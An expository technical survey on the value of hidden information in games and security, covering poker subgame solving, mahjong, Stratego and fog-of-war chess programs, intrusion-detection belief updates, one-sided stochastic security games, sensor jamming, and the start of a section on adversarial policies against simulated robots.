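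*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a small game between two players, here called the owner and the guesser. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only the owner sees it. The owner can sell the coin, which earns $0.50 if it landed heads and costs $0.50 if it landed tails. If the owner plays instead, the guesser must guess how the coin landed. The owner loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. The game is zero-sum, so the guesser's result is always the opposite of the owner's, even after a sale.

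If the guesser says "heads" with probability *q*, playing earns the owner 1 − 2*q* on average when the coin landed heads and 2*q* − 1 when it landed tails. The owner picks whichever is better, selling or playing:

| Guesser's policy | Owner's best result with heads | With tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says heads | 0.50 (sell) | 1 (play) | 0.75 |
| Always says tails | 1 (play) | −0.50 (sell) | 0.25 |
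| Tosses a fair coin | 0.50 (sell) | 0 (play) | 0.25 |
| Says heads 25% of the time | 0.50 (either) | −0.50 (either) | 0 |
| Sees the coin and is always right | 0.50 (sell) | −0.50 (sell) | 0 |

A guesser that can't see the coin can therefore do exactly as well as one that can. Neither can hold the owner below 0, because the owner can average 0 by always selling. (Brown and Sandholm later print the best probabilities the other way round, as 75% heads and 25% tails, which would let the owner average 0.50.)

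The guesser does no worse here for not seeing the coin, but it has to play differently. A guesser that sees the coin just gives the right answer and doesn't need to know the selling prices. One that can't see it has to randomise, with probabilities that depend on those prices. If tails were the lucky side instead of heads, the guesser should say heads 75% of the time, even though the game after the owner decides to play would be the same.

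A game-tree subgame is the remainder of a game from some point on, such as the part that follows the decision to play. A chess program can analyse the current position without considering moves the players could have made earlier but didn't. The guesser can't analyse the subgame in isolation like this, because the best guess depends on what the owner could have earned by selling.

The information gap is zero only because selling is attractive enough to the owner. If selling cost the owner $0.50 whichever way the coin landed, a guesser that saw the coin would win $0.50 a round. A guesser that couldn't see it would do best to guess at random, and the owner would always play and break even, so the gap would be $0.50.

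The gap also depends on how well the owner plays. Suppose the original selling prices apply and the owner follows a fixed policy, playing 75% of the time when the coin is heads and 50% of the time when it is tails. A guesser that knows this policy but can't see the coin should always say heads, which wins about $0.19 a round on average. If it could see the coin, it would win about $0.69. Seeing the coin is therefore worth $0.50 a round against this owner, but nothing against one that always sells.

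### Re-solving the rest of the game during play

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players can bet any amount they have, has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. That is too many to solve the game in advance, so programs solve a simplified version that treats similar hands as the same and allows only a few bet sizes. Brown and Sandholm call the resulting policy a blueprint. During play, a program can work out a more detailed policy for the subgame it has reached.

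The obvious way to do this is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. Suppose the blueprint has the owner play with 75% of heads and 50% of tails. By Bayes' rule, the coin is then heads with probability 0.6 once the owner decides to play, so the guesser should always say heads. But a real owner can sell every coin that lands heads and play every one that lands tails, for an average of $0.75. Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe. A safe method guarantees that the new policy is no more exploitable than the blueprint:

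1. The program lists every hidden state that fits the public actions. It weights each by the probability of chance and of its own earlier actions, without assuming anything about the opponent's choices. In the coin game, heads and tails each get a weight of 1/2.
2. For each hidden state, it calculates the most that the opponent could earn from there against the blueprint. These are the alternative payoffs.
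3. It adds an imaginary choice to the start of the subgame, which lets the opponent take the alternative payoff or play on.
4. It solves this enlarged subgame and follows its own side of the solution.
5. It repeats the process as play continues, for instance when the opponent makes a bet that the simplified game didn't include.

Suppose the blueprint has the guesser say heads half the time, say tails a quarter of the time, and forfeit the remaining quarter, paying the owner $1. An owner who plays against this strategy earns $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails, so these are the alternative payoffs. If the new policy always said heads, an owner holding tails would refuse the $0.50 and play on for $1. The solution has to prevent this, so the guesser can't say heads more than 75% of the time.

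Several policies may pass this test, including the blueprint itself, and methods differ in how they choose between them. One method pushes the owner's results as far below the alternative payoffs as possible. Brown and Sandholm improve on it by counting "gifts". For example, an owner with heads who plays gives up a sale worth $0.50 for a move worth 0 against the blueprint. The guesser can therefore let an owner with heads earn up to $0.50 and concentrate on defending against tails.

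| How the guesser chooses a policy | Chance of saying heads | Owner's best average |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the blueprint | 1/2 (forfeits 1/4) | 0.50 |
| Unsafe method | 1 | 0.75 |
| Safe method, largest margin | 5/8 | 0.375 |
| The same, counting the gift | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Alternative payoffs taken from perfect play | 1/4 | 0 |

A program that re-solves more than one subgame has to split a gift between them, not use all of it in each. Suppose a public coin toss sends play to one of two identical subgames. If the program re-solves only one of them, it can let the owner earn an extra $1 there with heads, because that adds only $0.50 on average. If it did this in both, playing would be worth $1, which is more than selling.

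The last row of the table assumes that the program knows what each hidden state would be worth if both sides played perfectly. A real program can only estimate this, so the strict guarantee is lost, but even a crude simplified game can give a good estimate. In one smaller form of poker, a simplified game 0.02% of the full size estimated the second player's advantage at 35 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand. The true figure was 37, although an opponent could beat one of the policies from the simplified game by 112 thousandths per hand.

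Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in another poker game, with blueprints that sorted the hands into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups. These are some of the results, in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 284 | 165 | 41 |
| Unsafe | 66 | 38 | 397 |
| Safe, payoffs from the blueprint | 180 | 102 | 23 |
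| Estimated payoffs, with gifts and an allowance for errors | 49 | 39 | 10 |

The unsafe method did surprisingly well with the first two blueprints, but with the best blueprint it made the program nearly ten times as exploitable.

These game-tree subgames have little in common with the observation-based subgames in Ma and colleagues' SUB-PLAY. In SUB-PLAY, a prey can move back and forth between subgames as predators come into view, and it learns its policies before the attack. A poker game never leaves a game-tree subgame once it enters one, and the program solves that subgame during play for all the hands that either player might hold. SUB-PLAY also does not need alternative payoffs, because its victims' policy is fixed.

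### Beating poker programs without seeing their cards

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how much a player could win from leading poker programs if it knew their policies but not their cards. An exact best response would have taken too much computation, so they used an approximation called local best response.

The method starts by treating every pair of cards the opponent could hold as equally likely. After each of the opponent's actions, it uses the opponent's policy to calculate how likely that action was with each pair, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. When choosing its own action, it assumes that the opponent may fold immediately but that otherwise nobody will bet again.

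Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, nobody has bet in this round, and the method has a 40% chance of having the better hand. Checking, which means passing without a bet, is then worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 chips. Now suppose that the opponent would fold half of its possible hands to a bet of 10 chips, and that the method would beat the remaining hands 30% of the time. The bet is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5

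so the method bets.

Because the method plays by the ordinary rules, an exact best response would win at least as much. Its average winnings are therefore a lower limit on exploitability. Here they are in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Program | Only calls or folds | A few bet sizes | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
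| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Program that doesn't group hands | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

In the last two columns, the method only checked or called in the first two betting rounds. A player that folds every hand loses 750 on average, so the first four programs would have been much less exploitable if they had folded every time. Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in that year's main competition for poker programs, where the margins in matches among the top three were under 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

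Lisý and Bowling blame most of the losses on the way the programs grouped their hands. The program in the last row distinguished every hand but covered very few bet sizes, and it lost heavily when local best response used other sizes. With only the covered sizes, an exact best response would have won 90 against the program, while local best response lost 536. The negative results in that row therefore don't mean the program was safe against the bets it covered.

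The approximation can also do worse when it has more options. Against Hyperborean 2013, it won only 619 when it could use all 56 bet sizes from the first round on, because it bet too much before it had learned enough about the opponent's cards.

All these winnings came from knowing the opponent's policy. We can also calculate what seeing the cards would add against a very simple opponent that always calls. If each player starts with 200 big blinds, the best response without seeing the opponent's cards is to wait until all the community cards are dealt, then bet everything if the chance of winning is above 50%. This means betting in half the hands and winning about three-quarters of those bets, for an average profit of about 50 big blinds a hand. A player that could also see the opponent's cards would bet everything on the half of hands it was certain to win, and would average about 100.

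The next generation of programs relied much less on simplified games during play. From the third betting round onwards, Brown and Sandholm's Libratus re-solved the rest of the game without grouping hands, and did so again after every later bet by its opponent. In a smaller game that tested unexpected bet sizes, treating each bet as a similar one in the blueprint gave an exploitability of 1,465, and re-solving reduced this to 119. In January 2017, Libratus beat four top professionals by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. The professionals had 20 days to look for weaknesses, but a match against people gives only a rough idea of exploitability.

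### Exploiting mistakes without taking risks

A policy that is safe against everyone may win very little from a weak opponent. In the coin game, the guesser that says heads 25% of the time averages 0 whatever the owner does, so it gains nothing from an owner that plays with 75% of heads and 50% of tails. To profit from this owner, it has to say heads more often:

| Chance of saying heads | Average gain from this owner | Average loss to the best-responding owner |
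|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The guesser risks four times as much as it expects to gain. If it is sure that the owner's policy is fixed, it should always say heads. If the owner might be pretending, it may prefer a smaller gain. Johanson and Bowling's poker method makes a similar compromise by relying on its model of the opponent only as far as the data support it.

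Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm studied when a player can exploit an opponent over many rounds and still be sure of averaging at least the value of the game. They found that the player can risk what the opponent has already given away through mistakes. In the coin game, the owner can't give anything away to a guesser that plays safely, since selling and playing earn the same. But suppose the owner could also throw the coin away at a cost of $1.25, which is at least $0.75 worse than selling, whichever way the coin landed. If the owner did this, the guesser could safely say heads for one round, because it would lose at most the $0.75 it had just been given. A lucky guess wouldn't count as a gift, because the guesser wins some rounds by chance even against a perfect owner.

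A less exploitable program doesn't always win more. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four competition programs in Lisý and Bowling's tests, but it had lost to Slumbot when they played each other.

### Training with the hidden tiles and cards in view

Developers can show a program hidden information during training even if the program won't have that information when it plays. *Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) did this for Japanese mahjong. Each of the four players holds up to 13 private tiles, and more lie face down in the wall. On average, more than 10⁴⁸ arrangements of the hidden tiles are consistent with what a player can see.

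Li and colleagues first trained an "oracle" that could see every tile. They describe it as far stronger than an ordinary player could be, but they don't put a number on its lead. Simply training an ordinary program to copy the oracle didn't work well, because the ordinary program couldn't see the tiles behind the oracle's choices. They therefore took the hidden information away gradually. The training program kept each hidden input with a probability that fell from 1 to 0, until the oracle had become an ordinary player. (In early experiments, training the two side by side and limiting how far they could drift apart also worked well.)

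To test this, they trained versions with and without the oracle stage on 1.5 million games each, then had each version play a million games against three copies of a weaker program. The version with the oracle stage ranked higher. This shows that hidden information can help a program learn, but it doesn't measure what the information is worth in play, because neither version could see the hidden tiles during the test.

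The final program, Suphx, played 5,760 games on a popular mahjong site. Its long-run rank was 8.74 dan, compared with 7.46 for a group of top human players and about 6.6 for each of the two best earlier programs.

Dou dizhu is a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, competes against two others, who have to cooperate without seeing each other's cards. PerfectDou, a program from 2022, uses everyone's cards in training but not in play. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, compared it with the program from *DouZero* (2021) and with their own program, Ataraxos. The programs swapped roles and played the same deals again, so that neither benefited from better cards. These are the average scores:

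| Program | Against PerfectDou | Against DouZero |
|---|---|---|
| PerfectDou | – | 0.142 |
| Ataraxos, without search during play | 0.152 | 0.286 |
| Ataraxos | 0.199 | 0.350 |

PerfectDou's lead over DouZero was about 35 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the two programs differ in other ways, so the score of 0.142 can't all be credited to training with the hidden cards. The score also doesn't measure the value of having more information than an opponent during play, because both programs had the same view then.

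### Chess in the fog

In fog-of-war chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to, and they win by capturing the enemy king. A player often can't tell which of a million, or sometimes a billion, possible positions is the real one. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) present Obscuro, which they describe as the first superhuman program for this game.

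Poker programs such as Libratus consider every state that the players can't jointly rule out. In two-player hold'em, there are at most about 1.6 million such states. In fog-of-war chess, there can be 10¹⁸, because a player also has to account for positions that the opponent might consider possible, positions that the opponent might think the player considers possible, and so on. In one of Zhang and Sandholm's examples, nine such steps connect two positions that look completely different.

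Obscuro limits how far it follows this chain. It keeps a list of the positions that fit its own observations and samples up to a few hundred of them. It then builds a game-tree subgame around the sample, but leaves out any position from its earlier analysis if it knows the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled that position out. It solves and extends this subgame until its time runs out. The method isn't always safe in theory, because the omitted positions could still affect the best move. Obscuro evaluates positions with an ordinary chess program that assumes both sides can see the whole board.

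| Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier program | 834 | 33 | 133 |
| Human players of varying strength | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| Top-ranked human player | 16 | 0 | 4 |

Obscuro randomises less than the strategy it calculates. It chooses between at most three moves, and only when it calculates that doing so is safe. Otherwise it plays the move with the highest probability. It scored 70% against a version without these limits. A predictable guesser loses the coin game, but this match doesn't show whether the limits made Obscuro more exploitable, because the other version wasn't trained to exploit it.

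### Guessing the pieces in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type stays hidden until it battles an enemy piece. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier program, DeepNash, ranked third on the Stratego site Gravon. Sokota and colleagues object that most strong players had left the site by then, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed policy, which they could have tried to exploit.

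In a harder test, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. He knew that it wouldn't adapt to him, and he earned extra money for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. Training it cost less than $8,000.

Before each move, Ataraxos uses a neural network to generate likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. The network learned from games that Ataraxos played against itself, where the true arrangement was available. The program plays out each candidate move from these arrangements, then shifts its usual policy towards the moves that did best. Sokota and colleagues tested several versions and rated them on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64%:

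| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 |
| Search, assuming the opponent had arranged and moved its pieces at random | 2,148 |
| Search with learned beliefs | 2,218 |
| The same, but free to move far from the usual policy | 1,733 |

The learned beliefs added 70 rating points over the version that assumed random play, which corresponds to an expected score of about 60% against that version. The two ratings' 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the true difference could be much smaller.

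In the last row, the program was far weaker with the search than without it. The search found moves that worked well against Ataraxos's own way of playing but not against other opponents. This is much the same mistake as in unsafe subgame solving, which relies too heavily on the opponent having followed the blueprint.

Programs can also become very strong at such games with simpler training. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that learned a strategy game with hidden information by playing against itself, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

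To measure the information gap in Stratego, one could let Ataraxos search from the opponent's true arrangement and compare its results with those of the version that has to guess it. The ratings above don't include a version that sees the true arrangement, so the 70 points measure only what Ataraxos gained from better guesses.

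## What does a defender lose when it cannot see the attacker?

A defender that can't see its attacker has to act on alerts, so it sometimes responds when there is no attack and sometimes misses a real one. Better sensors reduce both mistakes, but an attacker that knows how the sensors work can slow down until the alerts reveal nothing. Researchers often assume the worst case, in which the attacker sees everything. This gives the defender a reliable guarantee, but it can lead to a poor choice of defence if the attacker sees very little.

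### What an alert is worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that an intruder is in its network. Each hour, a sensor raises an alert with probability 0.9 if there is an intruder and 0.05 if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, one alert raises the company's belief to

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15

Each alert multiplies the odds of an intruder by 0.9/0.05 = 18, so a second alert raises the defender's belief to about 77% and a third to 98%. This assumes the sensor's errors are independent. If a nightly backup sets off every alert, the second alert gives the defender no new information.

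The company also has to decide when to act. Suppose that disconnecting the network for an hour costs $1,000 and leaving an intruder alone for that hour costs $10,000. The company should then disconnect whenever its belief is above 10%, so one alert is enough. These are its average costs for a single decision:

| What the company sees | Best policy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never disconnect | $100 |
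| One hour of alerts | Disconnect after an alert | $69 |
| Whether there is an intruder | Disconnect if there is | $10 |

A defender that sees only alerts does about $59 worse than one with a full view. False alarms account for about $50 of this and missed intruders for $9. The sensor is more likely to be wrong when an intruder is present, but intruders are so rare that about 85% of alerts are false.

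### An attacker that slows down

Now suppose that the intruder has taken over an employee's account and is copying files through it. Each file has a 5% chance of setting off an alert. The employee's own work, which stops while the intruder has the account, sets off an alert in 5% of hours. At 45 files an hour, the intruder sets off at least one alert in 90% of hours, as in the example above. The table shows roughly how long a defender that knows the intruder's speed would take to go from a belief of 1% to 95%:

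| Files copied per hour | Chance of an alert each hour | Hours until 95% sure | Files copied by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.90 | 3 | 140 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 23 | 160 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 120 | 370 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 400 | 800 |
| 1 | 0.05 | Never | No limit |

When the intruder works at one file an hour, alerts are as common as they would be without it. Each alert multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 0.05/0.05 = 1, and each quiet hour multiplies them by 0.95/0.95 = 1, so the defender's belief that an intruder is present stays at 1% however long it watches. The sensor still limits the damage, because the intruder has to work 45 times more slowly to avoid detection.

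A defender that assumes the wrong copying speed can become more confident that there is no intruder when there is one. If it assumes that any intruder copies 45 files an hour, it treats every quiet hour as strong evidence that nobody is there. An intruder that copies 7 files an hour causes six times as many alerts as the employee does, but the quiet hours outweigh the alerts, so the defender's belief that an intruder is present falls on average. The same happens at any speed up to about 11 files an hour.

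The defender can make hiding harder by checking a second measure, such as which folders the account opens. The intruder then has to match the employee's normal behaviour on both measures at once, and a real intruder may not know what that behaviour looks like.

### Planning for an attacker that sees everything

*Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček) studies one-sided zero-sum games, in which the defender receives only signals, while the attacker knows the full state and the full history, including what the defender has observed.

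Assuming a fully informed attacker is cautious because an attacker can always ignore what it sees, so a defence that guarantees a score against this attacker guarantees at least that score against any other. Khakpour and Parker (2022) use the same argument for computer networks in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis*. Horák and Bošanský (2016) acknowledge in *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* that such an attacker is rare in practice, but a defender usually doesn't know what its attacker can see.

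Even this attacker doesn't know the defender's next move. Horák and Bošanský give an example in which a pursuer and an evader move simultaneously among three points. If the pursuer chooses each point with equal probability, it catches the evader with probability 1/3 each round, so the evader has less than a 2% chance of lasting ten rounds. If the evader could see the pursuer's move before making its own, it would always escape.

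Planning for the worst has a price. Suppose one guard protects two gates, the first worth 1 to the attacker and the second worth 0.5. The defender loses these amounts on average:

| Guard's policy | Attacker sees the guard | Attacker knows only the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always at the first gate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| At the first gate two-thirds of the time | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A defender that prepares for an attacker with a full view keeps the guard at the first gate. If the attacker can't see the guard, the defender loses 0.17 more than necessary. The defender loses the same extra amount if it prepares for an attacker that can't see the guard but faces one that can.

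The one-sided model can also fail to distinguish good defences from bad ones. Suppose a company hides a password on one of 100 servers and a thief has time to search only one. A thief who sees everything always finds the password, so the model rates every way of choosing the server as equally bad, even using the same one every time. But if the thief can't see where the password is and the company chooses the server at random, the thief finds it only 1% of the time. Horák points out in *Scalable Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games with Limited Partial Observability* that in some games a player can win only by reasoning about its opponent's uncertainty.

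Such reasoning can involve long chains of beliefs about beliefs, as in fog-of-war chess. Horák avoids these chains in a second type of game, in which both sides have hidden information but update their beliefs using only public signals, so each can calculate the other's belief. The game's value to the defender is convex in the defender's belief and concave in the attacker's, so on average the defender gains from extra public evidence about the attacker and loses from extra public evidence about itself.

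### How the value depends on the defender's belief

In a one-sided game, the defender's best score depends on its belief about the state. Suppose an intruder is in either the west or the east wing of a building, and a guard is choosing between three policies. The first two columns of scores give the result against the intruder's best response from each wing:

| Guard's policy | Intruder in west | Intruder in east | Average at 50% west | Average at 90% west |
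|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search west first | 80 | 20 | 50 | 74 |
| Search east first | 20 | 80 | 50 | 26 |
| Wait at the exit | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The intruder knows which wing it is in, so it can work out its best response without considering the guard's belief. The belief only sets each wing's weight in the guard's average, so the score of each policy is a straight line when plotted against the belief. The guard picks the highest line at its current belief, and the highest of several straight lines is always a convex curve.

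Convexity means information can't lower the guard's score on average. At a belief of 50%, the guard waits at the exit and scores 60. A sensor that points to the correct wing 90% of the time would move the belief to 90% or 10%, and the guard would score 74 either way. Seeing the intruder would raise the score to 80, so the information gap is 20 without the sensor and 6 with it. A sensor that is correct only 60% of the time would add nothing, because the guard would still do best to wait at the exit.

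### Solving a one-sided game

With thousands of states, a program can't calculate the best score for every possible belief. Horák and colleagues' program therefore calculates it only at beliefs that matter for the game it has to solve. This is known as a point-based method:

1. The program starts with a lower and an upper limit on the defender's score at every belief. The lower limit is what the defender would get by choosing its actions at random. The upper limit is what it would get if it could see everything.
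2. From the starting belief, the program simulates a game. It works out a policy for each side from the current limits, then follows the action and observation that contribute most to the remaining uncertainty about the score.
3. It continues until the limits are close enough for that stage of the game. Later stages can have wider limits, because later rewards count for less.
4. It then goes back through the beliefs it visited and solves a small optimisation problem at each. The solution adds a new straight line to the lower limit and a new point to the upper limit.
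5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the limits at the starting belief are close enough together.

The attacker can change its policy slightly to lead the defender to a belief very close, but not identical, to one the program has already dealt with. Similar programs for a single agent don't have to deal with an opponent that can affect the agent's beliefs. Horák and colleagues handle these nearby beliefs by making each calculation accurate enough to cover all beliefs within a small distance of the original. A finite number of these neighbourhoods covers every possible belief, so the program eventually finishes.

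Even with the solution, the defender's belief is reliable only if the attacker follows the policy the defender expects. In the building, suppose the guard starts by waiting at the exit, which guarantees 60. Later evidence makes it 90% sure that the intruder is in the west, if the intruder has behaved as predicted. The guard would now expect to get 74 on average by searching west first, but it would get only 20 if the intruder had misled it and was in the east.

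In Horák's solution, the defender remembers the score it has already secured for each possible state. At each step, it considers only policies that do at least as well in every state, then picks the one that looks best under its current belief. Poker programs that re-solve the rest of a game use a similar safeguard.

### How large a game can a program solve?

Horák and colleagues tested the program on three kinds of game, scored on a 100-point scale. They ran it until the two limits at the starting belief were within one point of each other.

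In the pursuit game, two pursuers start in one corner of a grid and the evader starts in the opposite corner. The pursuers know their own positions but don't see the evader until they catch it. In the intrusion game, an attacker tries to cross a network through two guarded zones. The attacker leaves a trace at every point it enters, and the defender may find the trace later. The attacker can remove the trace by waiting for one move, so it has to choose between speed and secrecy, like the intruder copying files.

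| Game | States | Possible transitions | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, 3 × 3 grid | 143 | 2,671 | 9 seconds |
| Pursuit, 3 × 6 grid | 1,299 | 34,807 | 3.5 hours |
| Intrusion, one guard in each zone | 964 | 9,633 | 3.5 hours |
| Intrusion, two guards in the first zone and one in the second | 4,656 | 121,239 | 27 minutes |

Doubling the width of the pursuit grid made the game about 1,400 times slower to solve. But the largest intrusion game took much less time to solve than one with about a fifth as many states. Horák and colleagues attribute the difference to coordination, which is harder with a single guard in the first zone.

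In the third kind of game, a patroller has a few moves to reach a target once an attack begins, but does not know whether or where one has begun. When the patroller had three moves, the program solved every game in less than 12 minutes, on maps with up to 15 targets. When the patroller had four, the program solved only 60% of the hardest set within ten hours.

The program starts from the defender's score with a full view and ends close to its score with a partial view. The difference between these two numbers approximates the information gap. Horák and colleagues report how long the calculation took, but not the two scores.

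Their games also discount the future by 5% per step, so a loss of 100 points after 100 steps counts as only 0.6 points. This makes a patient attacker look almost harmless. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* extends the approach to games without discounting, which end when play reaches a target state.

Computer networks have far more states than these games. A network of 20 computers, each either infected or clean, has 1,048,576 possible states. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) considers a network in which the attacker spreads from one computer to the next while the defender places honeypots, decoys that reveal and delay intruders. The paper replaces the full belief with a much shorter summary, such as the probability that each computer is infected.

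With 20 computers, this summary has only 20 numbers, but it omits how the infections are correlated. Two computers that each have a 50% chance of infection might always be infected together or never infected together, and the defender may need to know which. According to Horák, the method still gives a score that the defender can guarantee, but that score may be well below the best possible.

*The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Zheng, Jung and Lin, 2021) questions another assumption, that one player's actions stay private. If the defender can detect the attacker's actions, the attacker can reveal what it knows by acting on it, as a burglar reveals where the goods are by going to them.

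### Sensors under attack

So far, the attacker could avoid setting off the sensors but couldn't interfere with them. *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing* (Kulkarni, Han and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker that jams sensors and a robot that mistakes the jamming for ordinary equipment failure.

In their example, a robot leaves its starting point and may end up in either of two places, A or B. It needs to know which, because the safe move in one can lead to a trap in the other. One sensor covers the start and A, and another covers A and B. Together, their readings show exactly where the robot is. If the attacker jams the first sensor, the robot knows only that it is in A or B, and neither move is safe.

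An attacker that jams every reading can keep a robot waiting forever if the robot treats failures as random and plans to wait for a good reading. If each reading normally fails with probability 0.2, ten failures in a row would happen about once in 10 million attempts, so the robot is practically certain that it will soon be able to move.

If the robot had initially assigned jamming even a 1% probability, it would be 56% sure of an attack after three failures and 97% sure after five. A robot that assigns jamming a probability of zero can never discover it, because Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero whatever the evidence. The attacker could also jam only the readings that matter, so that the overall failure rate stays normal. This would work best if the robot had to keep moving and couldn't ask again.

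Kulkarni and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the situations where the robot believes it is certain to reach its goal but the attacker can make sure it never does. They call this the cost of unawareness. Their analysis considers only whether success or failure is certain, so it doesn't measure how much the robot loses on average.

### Learning what the attacker wants

A defender may see every attack and still not know what the attacker wants. In a zero-sum game, it can work this out from its own losses, but real attackers may value things differently from the defender. For example, a thief may take a small painting because he couldn't sell a more valuable one.

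The defender can learn the attacker's priorities by changing its policy and watching how the attacker responds. Suppose one guard protects two sites. The attacker values the first site at 4 and the second at 1, but the defender doesn't know this. If the guard is at the first site with probability *x*, the attacker expects 4(1 − *x*) from attacking the first site and *x* from attacking the second. The attacker therefore switches to the second site when *x* exceeds 0.8.

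The defender can find this point by repeatedly halving the range of possible values:

| Chance of guarding the first site | Site attacked | Possible switching points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | First | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | First | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.875 | Second | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 0.8125 | Second | 0.75 to 0.8125 |
| 0.78125 | First | 0.78125 to 0.8125 |

After five trials, the defender knows that the attacker values the first site between 3.6 and 4.3 times as much as the second. The defender can learn this ratio, rather than only a ranking, because the attacker is choosing between gambles, and the odds at which it switches depend on how much more it wants one site than the other. Ten trials would narrow the switching point to a range of about 0.001.

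*Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) develops this idea for games with many targets. Its algorithm starts with no knowledge of the attacker's payoffs and finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of trials that is polynomial in the size of the game. In each trial, the attacker has to learn the defender's new probabilities and respond to them as well as it can. A real attacker may need weeks of surveillance to learn them, and one that realised what the defender was doing could deliberately attack a site other than its best choice.

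### Automated network defence

Exact solutions are impractical to compute for most networks, so researchers also train defenders by trial and error. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023), Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler model an intrusion as a game in which each side decides when to act. They prove that the best policies use thresholds, like the company that disconnects its network when its belief passes 10%. They then train an attacker and a defender against each other in a simulation based on measurements from an emulated network. Hammar's thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), uses the one-sided model of Horák and his co-authors.

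The CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions, test automated defenders on simulated networks. In the second challenge, the defender protects 13 computers. It can inspect a computer more closely, remove malicious software, restore the computer to a clean state or set up decoys. In the fourth challenge, five defenders each protect part of a larger network. The rankings compare defenders that have the same partial view, so they don't show how much a full view would help.

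Khakpour and Parker's method needs no training. Their software scans a network for known weaknesses and maps how an attacker could combine them. The defender has a set of rules for responding to events, and the software looks for a way to use them that meets a goal, such as keeping the chance of a break-in below 10%. This is normally hard because the defender can't see everything the attacker does. But if the defender can observe every event that triggers a response, the software can convert the problem into an easier one with a full view. Khakpour and Parker prove that, for certain goals, a defence that works in the converted problem also works in the original.

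In one of Horák's examples, the attacker has the partial view. An intruder has to break through three layers of a network to reach its most important equipment. The defender detects each break-in with probability 0.2 and each theft of data with probability 0.1, both estimates based on a conversation with an expert. An intruder that reaches the third layer has therefore been detected with probability 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49, but doesn't know whether it has been.

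Once the defender detects the intruder, it can either throw it out or secretly keep it busy and limit the damage from its thefts. If the defender always throws intruders out immediately, which seems safer, an intruder that knows this policy can conclude that it hasn't been detected as long as it is still inside. An intruder still inside at the third layer has about a 32% chance of being watched if the defender throws out only half of the intruders it detects, and a 49% chance if it never throws any out. The intruder may then decide to destroy equipment while it still can, which the defender can prevent only by throwing it out in time.

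## Does hiding information protect a system?

Hiding information can stop a particular attack, but the protection often has drawbacks or doesn't last. Simulated robots that could no longer see their opponent almost stopped losing to an attacker that had beaten them 86% of the time, but they lost much more often to ordinary opponents. Hiding information from the attacker has had mixed results, and several recent attacks succeed with very little information. Secrecy works best when the defender hides a fresh random choice, because a fixed design stops protecting the system once attackers discover it.

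### Robots that can't see their opponent

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid blocker tries to stop a humanoid runner from reaching a finish line. Each robot senses its own body and sees the position of the other's joints. The runner is the victim, and its policy stays fixed. The attacker had black-box access to the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million time steps.

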